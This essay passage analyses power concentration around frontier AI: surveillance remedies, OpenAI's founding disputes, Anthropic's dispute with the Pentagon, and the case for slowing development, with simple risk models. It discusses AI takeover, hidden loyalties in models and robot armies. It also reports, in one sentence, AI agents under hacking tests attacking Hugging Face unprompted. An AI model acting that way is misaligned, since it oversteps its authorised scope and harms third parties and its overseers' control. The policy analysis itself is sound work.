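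Experts disagree about whether existing measures are enough. The Stanford biologist Drew Endy told the *New York Times* that chatbots have a relatively limited net effect on biological risk at present, though he expects models built specifically for biology could change this. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that a good number of scientists consider existing measures sufficient. Chan and colleagues are less confident in them, partly because AI can design sequences that DNA suppliers' screening may miss.

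Defenders can respond faster to some threats than to others. A company can send a software repair to millions of computers within days, but a vaccine has to be tested and manufactured before it protects anyone. Bostrom therefore recommends slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, so that defences arrive before the dangers or soon after them. In biology, this is a reason to start work on defences early, since an attacker would need to succeed only once while a vaccine was still in development.

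### A remedy that would suit a tyrant

Targeted measures would fail against a weapon made of glass and batteries. Bostrom considers two general remedies for such a weapon: policing that stops nearly every attack before it happens, and a global authority that can make every state cooperate.

He illustrates the first with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI systems analyse the recordings as they come in and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. If this cost $140 per person each year, a government could watch the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global output.

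A ruler who wanted to find every dissident could use the same system. Bostrom acknowledges that better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might be nobody left to show a better way. He also notes that one dominant superpower could in theory serve as the global authority if it could impose its will in an emergency. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. In the formula for expected harm, the panopticon would reduce attacks from outside but increase both the harm a controller can do and the share of it that checks fail to prevent.

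Bostrom argues for acting early because surveillance on this scale would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. He suggests that governments could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. But a power-seeking successor could switch it on, and it would be hard to dismantle.

Present evidence supports much narrower measures. Biological attacks still require equipment, materials and skill, so governments can restrict access to these without watching everyone. Bostrom's own suggestions include background checks for staff in some laboratories, licences for amateur biologists, and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored suppliers. These measures would lower *N*, the term with the largest effect in the model, and would give a tyrant little to use against opponents.

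## The conduct of those who control frontier AI today

Studies of students and managers can only suggest what the heads of AI companies and defence departments are like. For a few of these people, there is also a public record of what they did and what colleagues alleged about them, drawn from private emails, court rulings and journalistic investigations. This record cannot show that any of them has a dark trait, because it contains no psychological tests and most of the accusations come from people who were suing them, competing with them or trying to remove them.

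### The fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

The founders of OpenAI worried from the start about who would control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is better than humans at most intellectual work. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman treated worry about who would control AI as a reason to build it rather than hold back. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles messages released through Musk's later lawsuit or by OpenAI itself.

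OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power. It was then a non-profit, and its founders began negotiating over a company that could raise such sums. Musk wanted to be the company's chief executive and a major shareholder. That September, he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would "change quickly" as the board grew to a dozen or more members.

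On 20 September, Musk's co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told him that the plan could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but they replied that his conduct in the negotiation had shown how important absolute control was to him. They wrote that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to build a company in which he could become a dictator if he chose.

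Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that, in the same email, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman they had not "been able to fully trust" his judgements during the negotiation. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. He left the board in 2018.

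These emails are better evidence than interviews because the writers were not addressing the public. But Sutskever and Brockman were also bargaining over their own positions, and a warning about dictatorship was a useful argument against giving Musk the job.

Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years. He later sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning to moneymaking behind his back. OpenAI replied in *The truth Elon left out* that Musk himself had never treated it as an independent non-profit, and that in early 2017 he had asked its staff to help fix Tesla's self-driving program. Musk had founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023, and OpenAI's lawyers called the suit a tactic to slow a competitor. Musk denied this, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

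On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury found, after two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict, as OPB reported in *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI's leaders broke their promises. Musk called it a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal. By August he had not formally filed one, and his competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were continuing before the same court, according to a Chinese-language article on the legal site Mondaq.

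### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Altman told a Bloomberg conference in June 2023 that no one person should be trusted with this technology, and that it was important that OpenAI's board could fire him. The board fired him that November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members and giving few details.

Altman returned as chief executive within a week. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing power, had offered him a job, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to follow him there unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, said he regretted his part in it and signed the employees' letter. All but one of the directors who had dismissed Altman left the board.

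The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, but not a full report. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its authority, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Fortune (2025), by contrast, reported that people had initially attributed the firing to concerns about Altman's leadership and his communication with the board, particularly on AI safety. Altman said he should have handled a conflict with one director more gracefully.

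In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz returned to these events in a profile for *The New Yorker*, under a headline about whether Altman could be trusted. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who now leads Anthropic. Farrow and Marantz call the memos "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Altman gave the reporters many interviews, as Daring Fireball noted in *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026).

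The accusers had worked closely with Altman, so they were in a good position to judge his conduct. But they were less independent of one another than their number suggests. Sutskever co-signed the 2017 email and wrote memos in 2023, and he and Amodei both later founded companies that compete with OpenAI. Their account could still be true, but several accusations from the same small circle are weaker evidence than the same number from people unconnected to one another.

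The episode reveals more about the board than about Altman's character. A board's right to dismiss a chief executive restrains him only if the company can survive his departure. OpenAI's board was unusually strong on paper because it belonged to a non-profit, had no shareholders to please, and could dismiss the chief executive by a simple majority. But most of OpenAI's value lay in its staff, who could resign together and go to work for Microsoft, so the directors had to choose between taking Altman back and overseeing an empty company.

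Employees may have had good reasons to want Altman back. Many held shares whose value depended on the company's survival, many presumably admired him, and the board had barely explained its decision. Subordinates usually limit a leader's power because he needs their cooperation. Whatever their reasons, these employees instead protected Altman from the board that was supposed to limit his power.

Automation would change this in a way that is hard to predict. AI systems that did most of the research would not threaten to resign. The board could replace a chief executive more easily than in 2023 if it controlled those systems, but if the chief executive controlled them, the directors might dismiss him and then be unable to operate the company.

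### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US defence department began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025, under a usage policy written for government. That September it demanded that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

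The talks collapsed in early 2026. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The label, which the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries, stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

The two sides disagree about who should decide, and even about what the company refused.

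| Question | Defence department | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who should set the limits? | The government, within the law, because a private supplier shouldn't dictate how the military uses what it buys | The military should make operational decisions, but a supplier may exclude broad areas of use |
| Which uses did Anthropic exclude? | Battlefield management and weapons development, among others | Only mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |
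| Is the company a risk? | Yes, because it could alter Claude so that it fails to do authorised work | No, because the law is aimed at hostile foreign actors, and the label punished the company for speaking publicly |

The department has a serious democratic argument. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and a general who relies on a model needs to know that it will work. If every supplier could veto uses it disliked, a few executives would hold part of the country's military power.

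As part of Anthropic's case, Amodei argues that today's models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. "All lawful uses" is also a weaker limit than it sounds if the law is out of date. Amodei gives the example of a government recording every conversation held in public, which he thinks would probably be constitutional in the United States. Such recording was once pointless because nobody could sort through so much material, but AI could use it to estimate the loyalties of most citizens.

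The courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one of the two designations as "illegal and baseless". Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains that she found the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the department had based its risk assessment on a misunderstanding of the technology that Anthropic could easily have corrected.

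On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority saw "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The judges thought it enough that the company trains the model and could in theory send updates, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

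The appeals court's worry resembles the fear that AI models could have secret loyalties, since whoever trains a model can shape what it will refuse to do. But Anthropic stated its limits openly, and a government that knows about a limit can argue about it or buy from another supplier.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing. The government urged the full court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant a rehearing because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Also that day, Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to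 Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Judge Lin's finding that officials retaliated against a critic is the most authoritative judgement of anyone's conduct in the four cases. It is relevant to whether people in high office abuse their power. But it is one judge's finding about one decision, and officials can retaliate out of anger or political calculation without having an unusual personality.

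The dispute between Anthropic and the department is better evidence about how well checks on power work. A court restrained the executive, but only in part. The department had used two laws, which led to separate cases, and it had to win only one of them to keep contractors away from Claude. Even if Anthropic won both, the department would not have to accept Anthropic's limits, because it could still buy from a company that asks for none.

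### Whom Amodei fears

A month before the dispute became public, Amodei had set out his fears about power in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He worries more about people who use AI to seize power than about small groups who use it to destroy. He ranks the likeliest offenders in order of severity:

1. The Chinese Communist Party, which combines strong AI, autocratic rule and an existing system of high-tech surveillance.
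2. Democracies with competitive AI. They need such tools for defence, but the tools require so few people to operate that a government could get around the safeguards against using them at home.
3. Other undemocratic countries with large data centres, which could seize the machines and run advanced models on them.
4. AI companies, which train the models and in some cases are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users.

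Amodei admits that it is "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to list AI companies among those who might seize power. He writes that companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and that much of what they would need to do to take power would be illegal or very suspicious. But a company could use its products to manipulate its customers. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance can handle such risks, because its purpose is to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without oversight, and not to use their products as propaganda.

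His main fear about weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", with one person or a handful able to operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He also argues that competition may not keep power distributed. Even if several powers had equally good AI and none could defeat the others, each could still repress its own population, which would have no comparable AI to defend itself.

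His list ranks governments and organisations by their access to AI, political power and history of repression. He says nothing about their leaders' personalities, so the list supports the claims about technology and checks on power more than the claim that manipulative people reach the top. His ranking of democracies above companies fits nonplus's estimates.

Amodei's remedies are harder to reconcile. He wants to deny China advanced chips and arm democracies with AI, but he also warns that democracies may turn the same tools on their own citizens. He acknowledges that some of these dangers are "in tension with others". A country that rushes to stay ahead of China has less time to build the oversight he wants at home.

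On an Indian podcast in February 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said there was "a certain randomness" to how a few people had come to lead the AI industry. He said power had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that this made him at least somewhat uncomfortable (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*).

Luck can't fully explain who leads the frontier AI companies. Nobody could have known in 2017 how valuable OpenAI would become, yet its founders fought hard over who would run it because they thought that whoever did might control AGI. If the leaders had got their positions by luck, their characters should resemble those of the other people who tried to start such companies. That would not be reassuring, because nobody would have been screened out.

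### Whether the warnings are self-serving

Some critics suspect that executives issue these warnings out of self-interest. Quartz wrote that Amodei's essay "reads as a positioning statement" that presents Anthropic as the only company worrying aloud about a gold rush he is helping to lead. A stronger version of the suspicion is that warning that AI could conquer the world also advertises the product, and that some of Amodei's remedies would help his business. Keeping chips from China holds back Chinese competitors, and arming democracies with AI creates customers for American companies.

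According to Angelo, Amodei replied that "warning about risks is not in our commercial interest" and that calling one's own models dangerous is a poor way to sell them.

The evidence on whether Anthropic's warnings have hurt it is mixed. Opponents have used them against the company. In November a think tank aligned with Trump cited Anthropic's statements about the dangers of frontier AI when it asked the appeals court to deny a rehearing, as Foretek reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026). Anthropic also says that the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But the blacklisting followed its refusal to lift two restrictions and its public defence of them, so the loss is weak evidence about the effect of general warnings. The warnings did not deter investors, who put $81.3 billion into Anthropic when it joined the stock market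 in November, a record according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

The 2017 emails are harder to dismiss as marketing because OpenAI's founders voiced the same fear in private, before they had a product to sell. They did have other interests at stake.

A warning can also be true even if the person giving it profits from it. Pharmaceutical companies profit from warnings about disease, and doctors check those warnings against independent evidence. Warnings about AI and power can be checked against research on coups, surveillance and hidden loyalties, much of it by people outside the AI companies. An executive's motive matters more when listeners have to take his word about what an unreleased model can do, for example, or how well the company controls it.

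An executive's proposals may reveal more about him than his predictions do, because he has something to lose from a proposal that would restrict his own company. Amodei's call for scrutiny of AI companies would restrict Anthropic, as would his September 2026 call to slow the pace of development, if Anthropic follows through. A ban on selling chips to China would mainly restrict others.

### Two readings of the same record

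On one reading, these cases support the first premise. At OpenAI, colleagues of two of the most powerful people in the industry accused one of wanting absolute control and the other of deceiving them. In Washington, a judge found that officials had used national security powers to punish a critic. That this much has become public suggests there may be more such conduct that outsiders cannot see.

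On the other reading, only the technology is unusual. Founders often fight over who will run a company, former partners sue each other, and governments pressure suppliers. Accusations of dishonesty are common in such fights. These disputes became personal because the boards and rules that should have settled them were weak.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows what divides the two. Take an imaginary chief executive. Let *a* be the chance that colleagues would accuse him of manipulation if he were strongly manipulative, and *b* the chance that they would do so if he were not. Then

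odds after the accusations = odds before × (*a* / *b*)

If 4 per cent of chief executives are strongly manipulative and 90 per cent of those would be accused of it (*a*), the chance that an accused executive is strongly manipulative depends on how often the others are accused (*b*). If accusations are common in any fierce struggle for control, *b* might be 45 per cent, and an accusation raises the chance from 4 per cent to only about 8 per cent. If accusations are rare, with *b* at 9 per cent, the chance rises to about 29 per cent. Nobody has measured *b* for companies like these, so readers who start from the same facts can reasonably reach very different estimates. Even at the higher figure, the accused person is probably not strongly manipulative.

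The question is even harder because the definition of power-seeking depends partly on how much control a person's role requires. It is normal for the main funder of an ordinary start-up to ask for initial control. Musk's co-founders objected because they believed that OpenAI might build AGI, and that control of the company would then mean control over everyone. Whether a founder asked for too much depends on how powerful the technology turns out to be, which nobody knew in 2017.

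The evidence is also uneven across companies. Much is known about OpenAI because its founders went to court and its staff kept memos. No comparable archive exists for Google DeepMind or the leading Chinese companies, and Anthropic's internal disputes have had less exposure. These companies may have behaved better, or they may only have faced fewer lawsuits.

Ordinary rivalry under weak governance seems the better explanation of most of what happened, because it requires no assumption about anyone's personality. But it offers little reassurance to anyone worried about power-seeking people, since weak governance would restrain a manipulative leader no better than a decent one. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 adds little restraint, because it is legally unenforceable.

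No one screens the people who enter the industry. Sutskever and Brockman objected to Musk's terms for OpenAI because they feared giving him too much control, and the negotiation failed. Six years later he founded xAI, where he could take control without a co-founder's permission.

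## Whether slowing AI development reduces the danger

Since nobody screens the people who come to control frontier AI, slowing the technology might at least give legislators, auditors and engineers time to restrain them. Slowing it reduces the harm only if those three groups use that time.

### What the extra time is for

Suppose robots able to replace soldiers will arrive in three years, and a law requiring them to refuse illegal orders will take five years to pass. For two years, a ruler could deploy an army that obeys only him. Slowing AI by one year would halve that period, and slowing it by two would remove it. But if legislators relax and take a year longer to pass the law, a one-year slowdown would gain nothing.

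Lawmakers probably have the greatest need for the extra time that slower development would provide. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to act and AI can change beyond recognition in that time. He wants autonomous weapons to be subject to court orders and legislation, which would directly address the danger from heads of state. Auditors need time too, because so far they have found hidden loyalties only in models much simpler than those a plotter would use.

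Most of those who called for slower AI in 2026 wanted the time for other purposes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on alignment. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he would put more resources into operational excellence, alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models).

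Testing and interpretability could help auditors find a secret loyalty in an AI system, but alignment would not restrain the person who gives it orders. A slowdown could therefore greatly reduce the risk of AI takeover while doing little to reduce the danger from power-seeking people.

The two dangers also differ in when a slowdown is useful. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. But legislators didn't need a capable model to decide whose orders an armed robot should obey. Amodei favored waiting on regulation because he thought early rules might miss the real risks. That is a fair point about biological weapons or runaway AI, but people have worried for centuries about who commands the army.

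Delay can also increase the danger if courts and legislatures are getting weaker, because they will be less able to restrain whoever controls the technology when it arrives. During a one-year delay, for example, a leader who is replacing judges with loyalists could replace more of them.

### The race objection

The race objection is that if careful developers slow down, less careful ones will take the lead and produce much the same technology a little later. This is especially damaging to an argument about power-seeking people, since those who want control over others are the least likely to give up the chance because a competitor has scruples. A developer that stopped would also lose the revenue, staff and political influence it might have used to restrain the others.

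Developers have long reasoned that if they don't build AI, someone else will, as Altman did in his 2015 email to Musk. Amodei writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". In a column for the Indian Express, Sharma and Monalisa infer from his account that a company may recognise the danger of moving too fast but still decide it can't slow down because a competitor won't. Each company can then consider itself responsible even though the race as a whole is reckless.

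A simple model with invented numbers shows when the objection succeeds. Let *L* be the chance that a careful developer leads when AI becomes powerful enough to abuse. Let *a* be the chance of abuse if it leads, and *b* the chance of abuse if a rival does. The total risk is

*R* = *L* × *a* + (1 − *L*) × *b*

| Who slows down | Careful developer's chance of leading (*L*) | Risk if it leads (*a*) | Risk if a rival leads (*b*) | Total risk (*R*) |
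|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 9.5% |
| Only the careful developer | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.20 | 11.25% |
| Everybody | 0.7 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 4.75% |

If a careful developer slows down alone, it becomes half as dangerous, but the total risk rises because a rival is more likely to lead. If all developers slow down, none gains on the others and the total risk halves.

To find the point at which slowing alone starts to help, set the total risk after slowing equal to the original 9.5 per cent:

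0.025 × *L* + 0.20 × (1 − *L*) = 0.095

The solution is *L* = 0.6, so the careful developer should slow down alone if its chance of leading would stay above 0.6. Otherwise, it should slow down only if others do too.

### Which numbers people dispute

The objection depends on the gap between *a* and *b*. If every developer were equally dangerous, with a risk of 0.10, it wouldn't matter who led. The developer could then reduce the total risk from 10 per cent to 7.5 per cent by slowing alone, even if its chance of leading fell to 0.5. Most developers probably see themselves as the careful one, and outsiders have little evidence to check whether they are right.

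The model also assumes that the leading developer is the one who might abuse AI, but a president can buy AI from whichever company leads. The race objection is therefore strong when the danger comes from a foreign ruler or a ruthless company head, but much weaker when it comes from the developer's own government.

Slowing might also reduce *a*, the careful developer's risk, by less than half. If *a* fell only from 0.05 to 0.04, that developer would have to keep a 0.66 chance of leading for the slowdown to help. If nobody used the extra time and *a* stayed at 0.05, any drop in that developer's chance of leading would increase the danger.

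The fall in *L* depends on who the rivals are. A company that slows alone can lose its place quickly, since Anthropic and OpenAI keep overtaking each other. A law that slowed every American company would leave their order roughly unchanged, so the fall in *L* would then depend on how soon Chinese companies could catch up.

### How much of a lead the United States has

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* that Chinese companies are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without American work to learn from. The estimate relies partly on the think tank IFP, which reasons that the top American companies should be about 13 months ahead because they have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. IFP thinks Chinese companies close half of that gap through distillation,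 which means training their own models on the answers of American ones.

ChinaTalk compares the race between American and Chinese AI companies to cycling, where a rider close behind the leader faces less wind but loses some of that shelter if the leader slows. If learning from American models saves Chinese companies six months, and American companies hold each new model back for an extra six months, the gap may hardly change, because the Chinese companies have nothing new to copy for about six months. Limits on computing power would reduce the American lead more, though ChinaTalk doubts they would eliminate it.

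*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, similarly estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. The group adds that no American company can yet keep a determined state from stealing its models. If a company races ahead, China may therefore get its next model too. A company that slowed down and improved its security could have a larger lead over China when the most dangerous systems arrived.

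These estimates weaken the race objection, but they are uncertain. IFP had only a few experiments from which to judge distillation. American companies have also made their models harder to copy, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that copiers are collecting 90 to 99 per cent less data. If that lasts, slowing down would deprive Chinese companies of less, because they would already be getting less from American models. They would also be falling further behind, which would leave more room to slow down.

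The model can include a law of this kind. Suppose the 0.3 chance of a rival leading consists of 0.2 for other American companies and 0.1 for Chinese ones. The law halves the risk each American company would pose if it led, but doubles China's chance of leading to 0.2, and each American company's chance falls proportionally. Total risk falls from 9.5 per cent to about 7.3 per cent. The law stops reducing total risk only if China's chance of leading rises above about 0.34.

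However, this assumes that a Chinese lead would be no more dangerous than an American rival's. If the risk of abuse under a Chinese lead were 50 per cent, the same law would raise the total risk from 12.5 per cent to about 13.3 per cent. People who consider the Chinese government far more dangerous than any American company can therefore accept the rest of the model and still oppose the law. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China.

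### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped the unconditional promise, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Like the threshold in the model, the new rule makes slowing depend on whether Anthropic is likely to stay ahead. But if every company followed such a rule, none would pause in a close race, which is when they have the strongest incentive to cut corners.

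In July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which states that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. They wanted the ability to slow down together, and the race objection doesn't apply to a joint slowdown.

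That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without being asked to. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. There was also no equivalent of race officials to punish a company that didn't.

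OpenAI's pauses are evidence against the claim that a company in a race never stops. But they followed serious incidents, and Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI still released a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by late November. A company can probably stop for a few weeks and stay competitive, but nobody has tested what happens if it stops for a year.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei argued for slowing down now because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that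 he supports a slowdown only if it does not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies.

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Musk also endorsed the call to slow down, but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

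Musk's version might stop outside attackers from getting dangerous tools, but it could increase the danger from the people who run the companies. If research continues while releases stop, executives have stronger AI than everyone else for longer. Forethought lists such exclusive access as one of three risk factors for a coup. The AI Futures Project suggests a rule with the opposite effect. Companies could use a model for their own AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier, so the public would usually get a model before the company could use it to build the next one.

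### What followed by December

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring the pace of AI by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) explains that companies would agree not to pass a set score until they could monitor their models well enough. Pachocki did not name a first limit. He acknowledged that better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score, so a company could keep to the limit and still gain on its rivals.

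On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also said that it would not use a model for research into making AI more capable for 14 days after training it.

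Amodei (2026) announced this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". But he asked Congress for a law imposing a similar waiting period, of perhaps 60 to 90 days, on every frontier company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI may become. They wanted the whole industry to agree on safety rules so that careful companies would not lose out to careless ones. UA.News notes that they did not explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

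Critics questioned Amodei's motives. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and a former White House adviser had accused it in 2025 of using fear to get regulation that suits it. The size of the delay is easier to judge than the motive. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), published the day after Amodei's essay, estimated what each step would achieve. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), by Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project, had earlier estimated the effect of a much stronger rule, which would let companies use only 15 per cent of their computing power to make AI more capable.

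| Step | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week postponement | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait before a new model helps with AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, required by law | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 15 per cent limit from January 2027 | A runaway acceleration in AI research | About a year |

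The estimates come from one group's models. Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low, and the second and third assume that the waiting period applies for years to come. He also has a position to defend, since he wants companies to pause their AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China. Still, postponing one training run plausibly has little effect when the rest of the research continues.

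By this measure, Anthropic's delay hardly tests the race objection, because it is too short for the company to lose its lead or for a legislature to pass anything. Larsen and Dean consider even their one-year delay "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI takeover unless governments use it to set up something more durable. A year could be more useful against power-seeking people, because rules on who may command autonomous weapons depend more on political agreement than on scientific discovery.

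### What the governments did

Only governments can make everyone slow down, and neither Washington nor Beijing has tried to. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese response was that the proposal came from a "Cold War playbook". That suspicion is understandable, since Amodei's plan combined cooperation on safety with restrictions on the chips China can buy.

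Trump had not changed his mind by November. On the 19th he told a summit of Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government would not allow "anything to control or stifle" it, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk about AI. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to hold talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the work had begun. The Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes him as saying that the two sides were setting up a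 direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, and that he expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed, when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This part of the dialogue is the most relevant to the danger from rulers, because a human officer can refuse an illegal order. But the human involved may not be independent. A ruler who directed a robot army himself, or through one loyal general, would still be keeping a human involved.

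None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI, and the rivalry over technology has continued. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the United States restricted remote access to some advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that China objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

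The talks could still make a later slowdown possible, because governments that exchange warnings and testing methods learn how far they can trust each other. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain at most about a year by slowing alone, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. But unused computers would pile up during a long agreement, and whoever controlled them could advance very quickly if it collapsed. A power-seeking leader might see that as a reason to break the agreement.

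### The cost of delay

Slowing AI development also delays its benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. His forecast may be far too optimistic, but even if the benefit were much smaller, delay would harm people who are ill now.

Slowing down is worth this cost if

Δ*R* × *K* > *D* × *B*

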